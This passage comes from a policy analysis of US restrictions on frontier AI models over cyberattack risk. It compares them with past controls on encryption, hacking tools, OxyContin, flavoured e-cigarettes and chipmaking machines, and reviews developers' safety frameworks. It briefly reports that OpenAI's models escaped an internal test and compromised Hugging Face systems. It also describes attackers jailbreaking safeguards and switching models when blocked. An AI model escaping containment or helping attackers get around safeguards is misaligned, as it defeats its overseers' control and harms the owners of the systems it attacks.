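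Researchers could also compare how long rivals take to match skills that American companies sold with how long they take to match skills that were withheld. If rivals depend heavily on access, the withheld skills should take longer. Mythos Preview is one case, and it suggests that rivals catch up on a fairly fixed schedule with or without access, but researchers would need several more cases, including some in which no comparable American model was on sale.

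A larger test began this autumn, with Anthropic and OpenAI now hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for attempts to extract it. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though the company expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk adds that rivals can still copy the code a model writes and the actions it takes. If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by 6.5 months and the defences hold, that lag should grow noticeably over the next few generations of models.

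There are already signs that Chinese models are falling further behind, but the cause is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the lag could reach nine months. The US had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, which reportedly led Z.ai to postpone releases. Comparing ByteDance with companies that relied on Claude could help separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing distillation, provided ByteDance's researchers obey Zhang's ban. If the companies that relied on Claude fall further behind than ByteDance after similar losses of computing power, the loss of distillation is the likelier explanation. If they all fall behind together, the chips probably matter more, and holding models back would delay substitutes less than ChinaTalk expects.

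## Past controls on encryption, hacking tools, opioids and e-cigarettes

Governments have often restricted one version of a risky product while people could still get another. The clearest case among frontier models lasted only 18 days. Older controls lasted for years, and researchers have measured how users responded to those on opioids and e-cigarettes.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US rules classed encryption products as munitions and tightly limited their export, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. A company could sell a strong product at home but usually had to offer foreign customers a weakened one. The typical export version used a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995, a French researcher broke one such key in about eight days by trying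 values on idle computers. The American version of the same product could use a 128-bit key, which has far too many possible values to break this way.

Foreign customers who wanted stronger encryption could get it elsewhere, because the mathematics was public. In 1999 a survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Free encryption software also spread across borders. Michael Aaron Cody writes in Foreign Policy In Focus that federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program. The Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder rules in 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single review.

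The survey shows that substitutes existed, but not how many people used them. Most people rely on whatever encryption comes with their browser, so the controls may have kept many foreign messages readable for years. The controls also did lasting harm, because many web servers kept accepting the weak export keys after the controls ended. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using these keys. This attack, known as FREAK, also worked against Americans.

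Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton administration, compares the June order with these rules in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. Americans could use strong encryption throughout the 1990s, but in June they lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Swire thinks officials wanted this outcome and that export controls were just the legal tool they used.

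Cody concludes more broadly that governments can't embargo mathematics that has already been published. That holds for an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which attackers can copy as easily as Zimmermann's program, but not for Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic never published and which became unavailable worldwide in one evening. Substitutes for a frontier model also come from fewer sources, because only a few companies can afford to train a model like Mythos 5, while a good programmer could write strong encryption from a published description.

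### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement between countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its 41 members added controls on "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. According to Cody, the definitions were so vague that they also covered legitimate penetration testing. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to send that company a working demonstration. The Commerce Department proposed an American version of the rule but withdrew it because security researchers and companies objected so strongly.

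In 2017, the members narrowed the controls by exempting vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks, and the United States adopted a rule with similar exceptions in 2021. Katie Moussouris, who assessed Amazon's report in June 2026, helped the American delegation negotiate the 2017 change.

The controls on hacking tools are the closest precedent in subject to the June order, which also took a tool away from defenders because attackers could use it. But they are weak evidence about displacement, because the broad American rule never took effect and nobody could observe whether buyers turned to other suppliers. The 2017 solution would also be hard to build into a model. An exporter usually knows whether it is sending an exploit to the company that can fix the flaw, but Fable 5 receives only a request, and an attacker can claim to work for that company.

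### OxyContin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who crushed the original pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping that version and replaced it with a pill that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the new pill whole got the same pain relief. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, but heroin, which has similar effects, was cheap.

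*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) measured the switch to heroin by comparing states. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse had a correlation of only 0.019 with its heroin deaths. Afterwards, heroin deaths rose faster in states where misuse had been more common. Each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and a 0.8-point larger fall in misuse. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point by which the new pill reduced misuse. The result held when the researchers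 left out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely at about the same time.

Nationally, the heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill, which would make the pill responsible for as much as 80% of the growth. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison between states because it relies on predicting what would happen in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

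Monthly data also suggest that the reformulation of OxyContin caused the rise in heroin deaths. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) found that heroin deaths began to climb steeply in September 2010, the month after Purdue changed the pill. Shipments of oxycodone stopped rising in the same quarter. None of seven other opioids showed a similar change in trend, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely explanation.

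Evans and his co-authors also sorted states into four groups by their oxycodone supply and heroin deaths before the change. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly afterwards in every group except the one where both drugs had been common. The new pill may therefore have saved lives where few people misused oxycodone or where heroin was hard to find.

Neither team found a fall in total deaths nationally. Evans and colleagues describe this as one heroin death for each opioid death prevented, and Alpert and colleagues conclude that substitution "completely unraveled the benefits". Both statements are a little too strong, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest fall or a rise. The longer record looks worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that deaths involving fentanyl and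 cocaine later increased disproportionately in the most exposed states. They argue that the move to illegal dealers made illegal markets grow, and that total overdose deaths rose with them.

The new pill was not the only cause. A study cited in *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* found that the price of a gram of pure heroin fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008. The lower price probably explains why so many people could afford to switch to heroin, though such a gradual fall can't easily explain why deaths began rising sharply in one particular month.

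In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs. The sample was small, and because it came from treatment programmes, its members were probably more dependent than most users. Nobody has a similar survey of attackers who lose access to a model.

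Purdue's new pill resembles Fable 5's classifiers more than it does the June order. Purdue kept its product on sale and made it harder to misuse, while the government withdrew the product that was hardest to misuse. Some people who had trouble misusing the new pill looked for another drug, much as the ARTEX operator looked for another model after Opus 5.5 blocked the operator's work. But drug users who turned to heroin got something deadlier, while an attacker who gave up on reaching Mythos 5's abilities in June would have had to use a weaker tool.

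### Flavoured e-cigarettes

Seven US states and more than 385 localities restrict the sale of flavoured e-cigarettes, because fruit and sweet flavours attract young people. Users can switch to unflavoured e-cigarettes or to ordinary cigarettes, which are more harmful. *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US* (Ali, Vallone and colleagues, 2022) found that state restrictions reduced total e-cigarette sales by 25 to 31%, so unflavoured products did not make up for all the lost sales.

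Several studies suggest that cigarettes replaced some of the lost e-cigarette sales. *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2026) used retail sales from 2018 to early 2023 and estimated that shops sold 11 to 15 additional cigarettes for every small e-cigarette pod they did not sell. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) found 3.1 to 4.4 additional daily smokers for every five fewer daily vapers among people aged 18 to 29, except in Maryland.

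Reason Foundation's *Canada banned flavored vapes. Cigarette sales surged* reports a study in which provincial restrictions raised cigarette sales by nearly 10%. The foundation campaigns against such bans, and Friedman and Pesko also worked on the Canadian study, so these results are less independent than they look. But *Comprehensive E-Cigarette Flavor Bans and Tobacco Use Among Youth and Adults*, by another team, found a similar result for young adults, though no effect on people aged 25 and over.

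Other research finds little or no switching. In a study of 2.8 million Californian school students, 6.2% vaped in places with a flavour ban and 7.7% in places without one (UC San Diego, 2026). Cigarette smoking was about the same in both. The students were younger than the people in most of the other studies, and few Californian teenagers smoke, so cigarettes may not have been an attractive substitute for them. Early sales data were mixed. Of the four studies in *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions* that reported cigarette sales, two found a rise, one no change and one a fall.

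Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure a change. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared six states that restricted flavors with states that did not. Among people aged 18 to 24 in the six states, smoking in 2023 was 3.2 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in the other states.

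Yet smoking fell in both groups, from 6.7% to 3.8% in the states with restrictions and from 12.1% to 6.3% in the others. The second fall is twice as large in percentage points, but the proportional falls are close, at 43% and 48%. If smoking in the restricting states had also fallen by 48%, it would have reached about 3.5% instead of 3.8%. By that measure, the restrictions added about 0.3 points to the smoking rate, not 3.2.

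Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that smoking may have had less room to fall in states where it was already low. They also found that the additional smoking was mostly among people who vaped or used to vape, as expected if people were switching. Some young adults probably switched to cigarettes, but the number is uncertain.

There is better agreement about gaps in the rules. When federal regulators restricted flavoured cartridges in early 2020, they exempted disposable e-cigarettes, and adolescents quickly moved to those. *The impact of two state-level approaches* (Satchell, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) compared New Jersey, which restricted only flavoured e-cigarettes, with Massachusetts, which also restricted menthol cigarettes and flavoured cigars. In New Jersey, cigarette sales did not rise significantly, but sales of one group of flavoured cigars rose by 381%. In Massachusetts, sales of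 the same group fell by more than 99% and menthol cigarette sales fell by 95%. The study covered only the first months of each rule and counted only sales inside each state, so it would have missed smokers who shopped across the border.

A wider ban may also lead more people to quit. *Impact of state cigarette and e-cigarette flavors bans* (2025) followed people who both smoked and vaped, and estimated that 9% gave up both in Massachusetts, compared with 3% in states without bans. In *Responses to Real-World and Hypothetical E-Cigarette Flavor Bans Among US Young Adults*, 5.3% of young people who vaped but did not smoke chose quitting all tobacco as their response to an actual ban, compared with 34.5% for a hypothetical federal ban. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, but the difference is large.

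### Chipmaking equipment

A control can work well when one supplier makes the product and nobody else can copy it quickly. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced computer chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all of them, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept them out of China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers can make some advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and wastes more chips.

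Cody opposes export controls on AI models, yet he accepts that the limits on EUV machines have slowed China's progress towards high-end computing. He points out that chipmaking depends on heavy physical goods from a few producers, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. This objection, too, applies mainly to models whose weights are public, and it leaves out that training a frontier model takes many advanced chips. Limits on chipmaking can therefore also delay substitutes for American models, though they did not stop Z.ai from producing GLM-5.3.

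For a short time, the supply of the most dangerous cyber capability was as concentrated as that of EUV machines. In April 2026 Anthropic was the only company known to have a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but by late June officials were putting GPT-5.6 in the same class. ASML's rivals, by contrast, have not caught up in EUV machines after many years.

### What decided the results

| Restricted product | Main substitute | How the substitute compared | Did the control cover it? |
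|---|---|---|---|
| Strong American encryption | Foreign products, free software | Some were equally strong | No |
| Crushable OxyContin | Heroin | Deadlier | Already illegal, but easy to buy in many places |
| Flavoured e-cigarettes | Unflavoured e-cigarettes, cigarettes, cigars | Less appealing, or more harmful | Partly in Massachusetts, mostly not elsewhere |
| EUV machines | Older chipmaking machines | Slower and more wasteful | Partly |
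| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and other models | Less capable, with weaker safeguards | No, though officials delayed GPT-5.6 |

The danger of the substitute matters as much as the number of people who switch. If heroin were three times as deadly as crushed OxyContin (an invented figure) and a third of users switched to it, deaths would stay the same even if everybody else quit. In June the substitutes for Mythos 5 were less capable, which supports the order. But the displacement formula also includes how often an attacker gets past the safeguards, and by that measure the substitutes were more dangerous than Fable 5.

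Ease of switching explains some of the differences between places and age groups. A person who wanted heroin needed a dealer, and combined deaths rose fastest where dealers were already common. Younger people responded to flavour bans, but adults over 25 hardly did. Switching is much easier for an attacker than for people who used opioids or e-cigarettes, because a tool such as ARTEX can connect to several companies' models and DeepSeek is easy to find in any state. This suggests that attackers could switch faster than drug users did, at least for tasks that the other models can perform.

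New users may behave differently from established ones. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* cites a study in which flavour bans roughly halved the rate at which young adults took up vaping. Alpert and colleagues likewise thought that the new pill might prevent some people from becoming addicted, even though it pushed existing users to heroin. A restriction on a model could discourage someone who has never attempted a cyberattack but hardly affect a criminal group that already uses several models.

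These comparisons have serious limits. Addiction gives drug users a strong reason to find a substitute, even when that is very difficult. A thief who wants money may give up when hacking becomes harder, or turn to another kind of fraud, though a spy ordered to break into a ministry may be as persistent as any addict. Harm is also spread differently. Researchers can learn a lot about overdoses from averages over thousands of users, but averages over hackers would hide a single capable group that might do more damage than all the amateurs together.

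Open-weight models are harder to control than any of the physical products because they can be copied. The police can keep interrupting the supply of heroin because users have to buy more every few days, but an attacker needs to download GLM-5.3 only once.

The opioid studies also depended on conditions that did not hold for the June order. OxyContin had been on sale for 14 years, misuse was much more common in some states than in others, and officials recorded nearly every death. Even then, the rise in heroin deaths was still growing three years after the pill was reformulated. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it disappeared everywhere at once, and many victims of cyberattacks never learn which model the attacker used.

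## What policy could target instead

The June order named two models and did nothing about their substitutes, much as New Jersey's rule on flavoured e-cigarettes left flavoured cigars on sale. A government could choose a broader target, such as every model above some level of capability. It could also leave models alone and act on the chips developers need to train them, or on the software that attackers break into.

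### Seven targets

Some of these ideas were already circulating in June. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

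Others would focus policy less on models. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, wants to give as many defenders as possible access to advanced models and tighten limits on China's access to chips. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues for strengthening computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, asks governments to require AI developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control.

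| Target | Effect in June 2026 | How substitutes weaken it | Who bears the cost | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named model | Took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone | Attackers can use GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 or older Claude models | The developer and its customers, including defenders | The Commerce Department, in June |
| Every model above a capability threshold | Would have covered Fable 5, Mythos 5 and probably GPT-5.6 | Models just below the line and foreign models stay available | Leading developers and their customers | The official who spoke of a bar set by Mythos |
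| Every model with safeguards below a standard | Would probably have left Fable 5 on sale and caught some rivals | Foreign and open-weight models stay available | Developers with weak safeguards, and honest users who get more false alarms | Amodei, in part |
| Particular users, through vetting | Would have left Mythos 5 with approved defenders | Attackers can steal keys or use open-weight models | Small firms, independent researchers and foreigners | RUSI, if the criteria are public |
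| Open-weight releases | Would not have affected Fable 5 or copies of Kimi K2.7 | Existing copies and foreign releases remain | Researchers and firms that run their own models | Z.ai and Concordia AI, for stricter thresholds but not a ban |
| Chips and computing power | No immediate effect | Developers can rent chips abroad or distil other models | Chipmakers and Chinese developers | Ferren |
| Vulnerable software or biological supplies | Little effect within 18 days | Switching models doesn't help the attacker | Software makers, network owners, DNA suppliers and taxpayers | Stimson Center and OpenAI |

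Whether a rule targets capability or safeguards matters most for a model like Fable 5. In the earlier invented example of displacement, an attacker who succeeded with the well-guarded model A did 10 units of harm, but the average attacker did only 0.2 because so few succeeded. For model B, the figures were 4 and 3.6. A rule against any model that can do more than 5 units of harm removes A and leaves B on sale, while a rule against any model with which the average attacker does more than 1 unit does the reverse.

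The second rule is better aimed but harder to apply. Testers can rank models by capability with standard benchmarks, but a safeguard score depends on how hard the testers try, and one new jailbreak can change it overnight. An average score also obscures the risk from a determined group, which is what worried officials in June. Even so, a rough standard would have been more consistent than the order. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded far more often with Opus 4.8 than with Fable 5, so Opus 4.8 would also have failed any standard that Fable 5 failed on that test.

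A regulator could combine the two by demanding stronger safeguards as capability rises. OpenAI's internal rules work roughly this way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, rated the model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached, and said the rating called for stronger safeguards.

Policymakers would have to decide whether such a rule covers open-weight models. Users can remove these models' safeguards, so a capable one can't meet a demanding safeguard standard. Applying the rule to everyone would amount to banning open-weight releases above the capability threshold.

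Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, don't propose a ban. They would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't limit who uses it. They also favour releasing models in stages, as Z.ai did when it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. That gave defenders a head start of about a month at most.

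An American ban on open-weight models would have little effect on supply, because most of the capable ones are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars for open-weight models that meet set standards of safety and performance, and pay only on delivery. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting leading companies cooperate on security without risking antitrust penalties, provided they release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule after independent risk tests.

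Both plans might win customers from Chinese developers, but neither would take GLM-5.3 away from an attacker. They would reduce misuse only if the safeguards in the new models survived tampering. Tse and colleagues report that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the most durable safeguards, while a few steps of further training often defeat the alternatives. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, since a model that is good at programming already has much of the ability needed to write exploits.

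Vetting assesses the person making the request, which helps when the same request could come from a defender or an attacker. Some organisations got Mythos 5 this way in June. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for levels of access, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do. A large bank can easily prove who it is, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used code library may struggle to. Ferren thinks access should be wide even if some attackers also get it. He thinks AI companies may find it harder to pay for defenders' access after going public, and wants the government to make up the shortfall.

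Limits on chips work too slowly to stop an attack, but they may delay the next substitute for a restricted model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the June order "baffling", according to Just Security, because officials had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off allies from Anthropic's models. More chips would help Chinese developers build substitutes sooner, making restrictions on American models less useful.

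Repairing vulnerable systems is the policy option least weakened by the availability of other AI models. A network with strong passwords and current software is harder to break into whichever model the attacker uses, and many of the attacks this autumn relied on weak passwords. But the work is slow and involves millions of owners, which may be why governments find it easier to act on a few AI companies. The US government's own contribution may also shrink, since the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of its main civilian cybersecurity agency, according to the Stimson Center.

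### Foreign availability in export law

The American Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already states that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items that are widely available from foreign sources, and it requires a process for assessing such cases. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, "foreign availability" exists when a non-American source in fact offers an item of comparable quality, in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. Officials judge quality partly by what the item does and how well it performs. Even if an item meets the test, the President can keep the control on national security grounds while diplomats try to persuade the source country to stop supplying it.

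GPT-5.5 and the older Claude models would not have counted in June, because they are American. Kimi K2.7 would have counted, and quantity would not have been an obstacle, since anyone can copy a file. But the government would probably have won on quality. Kimi K2.7 could produce the output in Amazon's report, but the licence requirement applied to the whole of Mythos 5, which Kimi K2.7 could not match. By mid-September, GLM-5.3 would have made a control on Mythos Preview's exploit-writing hard to defend, but not yet a control on Mythos 5.

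The test fits AI badly, partly because it ignores domestic suppliers. Ignoring them makes sense if the aim is to keep a machine tool from a foreign army that can't buy any American version, but much less sense if a hacker abroad can subscribe to several American AI services. The test also leaves out safeguards, so it can't distinguish a rival that blocks attackers from one that helps them.

Lutnick used a power over emerging technologies that comes with similar considerations. When the government identifies a technology to control, the 2018 act requires it to weigh foreign progress, the effect on American developers, and how well a control would limit the technology's spread. But the act also lets the government impose interim controls by notifying a company directly. Kessler testified that no interagency review preceded the letter, which suggests that officials used this quicker route without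 first formally assessing the substitutes.

### What developers promise if a rival goes first

AI companies' own safety rules also address whether to keep restrictions when others offer the same capability without them. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025.

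OpenAI was still applying this set of rules, its Preparedness Framework, when it assessed Astra in September 2026. But the clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework. In that breach, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

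The conditions leave OpenAI considerable room to weaken its safeguards. If a rival's safeguards scored 20 on some scale and OpenAI's scored 80, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is the main limit, but it considers only the risk that a change would add. GLM-5.3 arguably already counts as a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a closed model with weaker safeguards would add little risk for any task GLM-5.3 can do. OpenAI nevertheless chose to strengthen its safeguards for Astra.

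GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic once committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with a weaker one. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues there that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

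Some of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their protections before going ahead. "Highly capable" means able to automate AI research, so these promises don't directly cover hacking. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks.

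The policy also limits how Anthropic can use the argument that others are just as dangerous. The company must admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. If it relies partly on this argument when the industry's absolute risk is high, it must compare its models and protections with competitors' in its published risk report and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

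In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He credits the company with admitting this in advance, but thinks it broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic is right that one company's restraint achieves little if attackers can switch to a rival. But if every company makes the same argument, no company is firmly committed, and a single careless release could lead all the others to relax their restraint.

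Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, saying that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found a median score of 18%. They warned that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several companies did, could let standards weaken collectively. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but relaxing safeguards under a clause in that framework would presumably not break it.

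The framework by Tse and colleagues also depends on what others have released. They recommend the most intensive testing when an open-weight model exceeds the best closed models, and lighter measures when it is well below them. As closed models improve, a model with the exploit-writing skills of GLM-5.3 would need less scrutiny. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up, so they advise developers to review the overall trend periodically.

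Developers have avoided this ratchet in biology by fixing the date of the baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, measures help for novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release can't make a new model look safer by either measure. But OpenAI's lowest level for cyberattack includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which improve every time someone publishes a better open-weight model.

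### From the June order to the September accord

The executive order of 2 June gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order's threshold is classified, so nobody outside government can check whether officials apply it evenly. According to Just Security, in 2025 the administration scrapped a scheme that would have required the Commerce Department to collect developers' test results on powerful dual-use models. Those results might have given officials some basis for comparing Fable 5 with its rivals.

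Three days after the order, the White House issued a national security memorandum directing agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American personnel depend on. A week later, the government's order led Anthropic to cut off allied governments that were using its models to find flaws in critical systems.

In autumn the White House relied even more on voluntary action. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that six technology companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor models for dangerous abilities, set up internal teams to check the controls, bring in independent evaluators, and have their boards oversee the process. ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* links the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord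 has no legal force, though its text allows for the measures to be made law later.

Every company that signed the accord made the same commitments, which is an improvement on singling out one model. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks the accord could also influence what counts as reasonable conduct for companies that did not sign (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). But none of the six signatories is Chinese, and the accord adds no remedy between voluntary requests and emergency controls. In October Trump set up a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities by around the beginning of February 2027.

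Binding rules would require an act of Congress. Anthropic has drafted a bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the bill as stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. He doubts that Anthropic's bill would be better than nothing, because it would override so much state law. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This argument favours rules about safeguards, an area where Anthropic does well.

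The European Union already has powers that apply to all comparable models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, either itself or through independent experts. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the classified threshold in the American order. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules by restricting a model's sale or fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

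These powers cover Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, and the Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't extend to the most powerful ones. The Commission could therefore act against Z.ai as well as Anthropic, but it could not recall copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. It may also have trouble getting information. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

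### Restricting a model while it has no equal

There is still a serious argument for restricting a single leading model when only one company has a dangerous capability, because the restriction then covers the whole supply. Attackers can switch only to something weaker, and defenders can use the delay to fix flaws. This opportunity ends once a second company catches up, so a government that waits for a general law may miss it.

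The administration had planned along these lines. Ferren writes that the White House hoped companies and agencies would use advanced models to repair as much software as possible before adversaries had similar tools. The Stimson Center is critical of restrictions but concedes that a temporary one may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead rests on similar reasoning.

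The limited release of Mythos Preview in April fits this argument well. Defenders had the model while the public did not, and an open-weight model took four to five months to match its ability to write exploits. The June order fits less well. Mythos 5 was still ahead of its rivals, but the order took it from the defenders who were supposed to use that lead. Fable 5's safeguards already kept most attackers from reaching the capability, so there was less to gain from withdrawing it.

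Ferren sees the same opportunity but proposes nearly the opposite policy. He thinks the government should use the months before China catches up to spread defensive tools widely, because a few approved companies can't repair everything. Suppose that 50 large partners each fix 100 serious flaws a month, and that wide access would add 2,000 smaller teams that each fix 5. Wide access would then raise the monthly total from 5,000 to 15,000. Whether the extra repairs are worth it depends on how many attackers would also gain access, and on whether the smaller teams look after software that the large partners ignore.

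A restriction of this kind needs a date or an event that ends it, because otherwise it can easily remain in force after the restricted model has lost the lead that justified it. Officials could have said in June that the controls would lapse once a comparable model was on sale, or after 60 days unless they published a reason to continue.

### Incentives to disclose

A developer that studies its models carefully and publishes the results gives officials more reasons to restrict those models. Anthropic had publicly warned about Mythos's dangers, and Sacks used those warnings against the company in June. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's "fear mongering", according to Just Security. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited controls but still called the order a significant escalation.

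Other companies could conclude that they are safer if they test their models less. Two developers might have equally dangerous models. One pays for outside testing and publishes a jailbreak, and the government withdraws its model for a month. The other doesn't test and keeps selling its model. The restriction has punished the first developer for testing rather than for the danger of its model, and next time officials will know less about both models. A single-model order is especially likely to have this effect, because it depends on what officials happen to hear about one company.

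So far, the two leading companies have continued to disclose risks. In August, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. In September, Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour.

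This counts against the strongest version of the objection, but not all of it. Nobody can count the warnings that companies decided not to publish. OpenAI had also seen that discussing GPT-5.6 with officials early led to a 13-day preview, whereas Anthropic received an emergency order. Companies may learn to tell the government more and the public less. That would suit Kessler, who wants companies to follow the voluntary process, but it would make it harder for outside researchers to check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

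RUSI argues that without a common standard, each company negotiates with the government alone, and one already in dispute with it has little power to refuse. If every frontier developer had to take the same tests and report the same kinds of findings, no company would stand out for being candid, and even those that test badly would have to disclose something.

### The cryptography request

In early December the US government reportedly tried to restrict research itself. The National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The New York Times reported the request, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses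 they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

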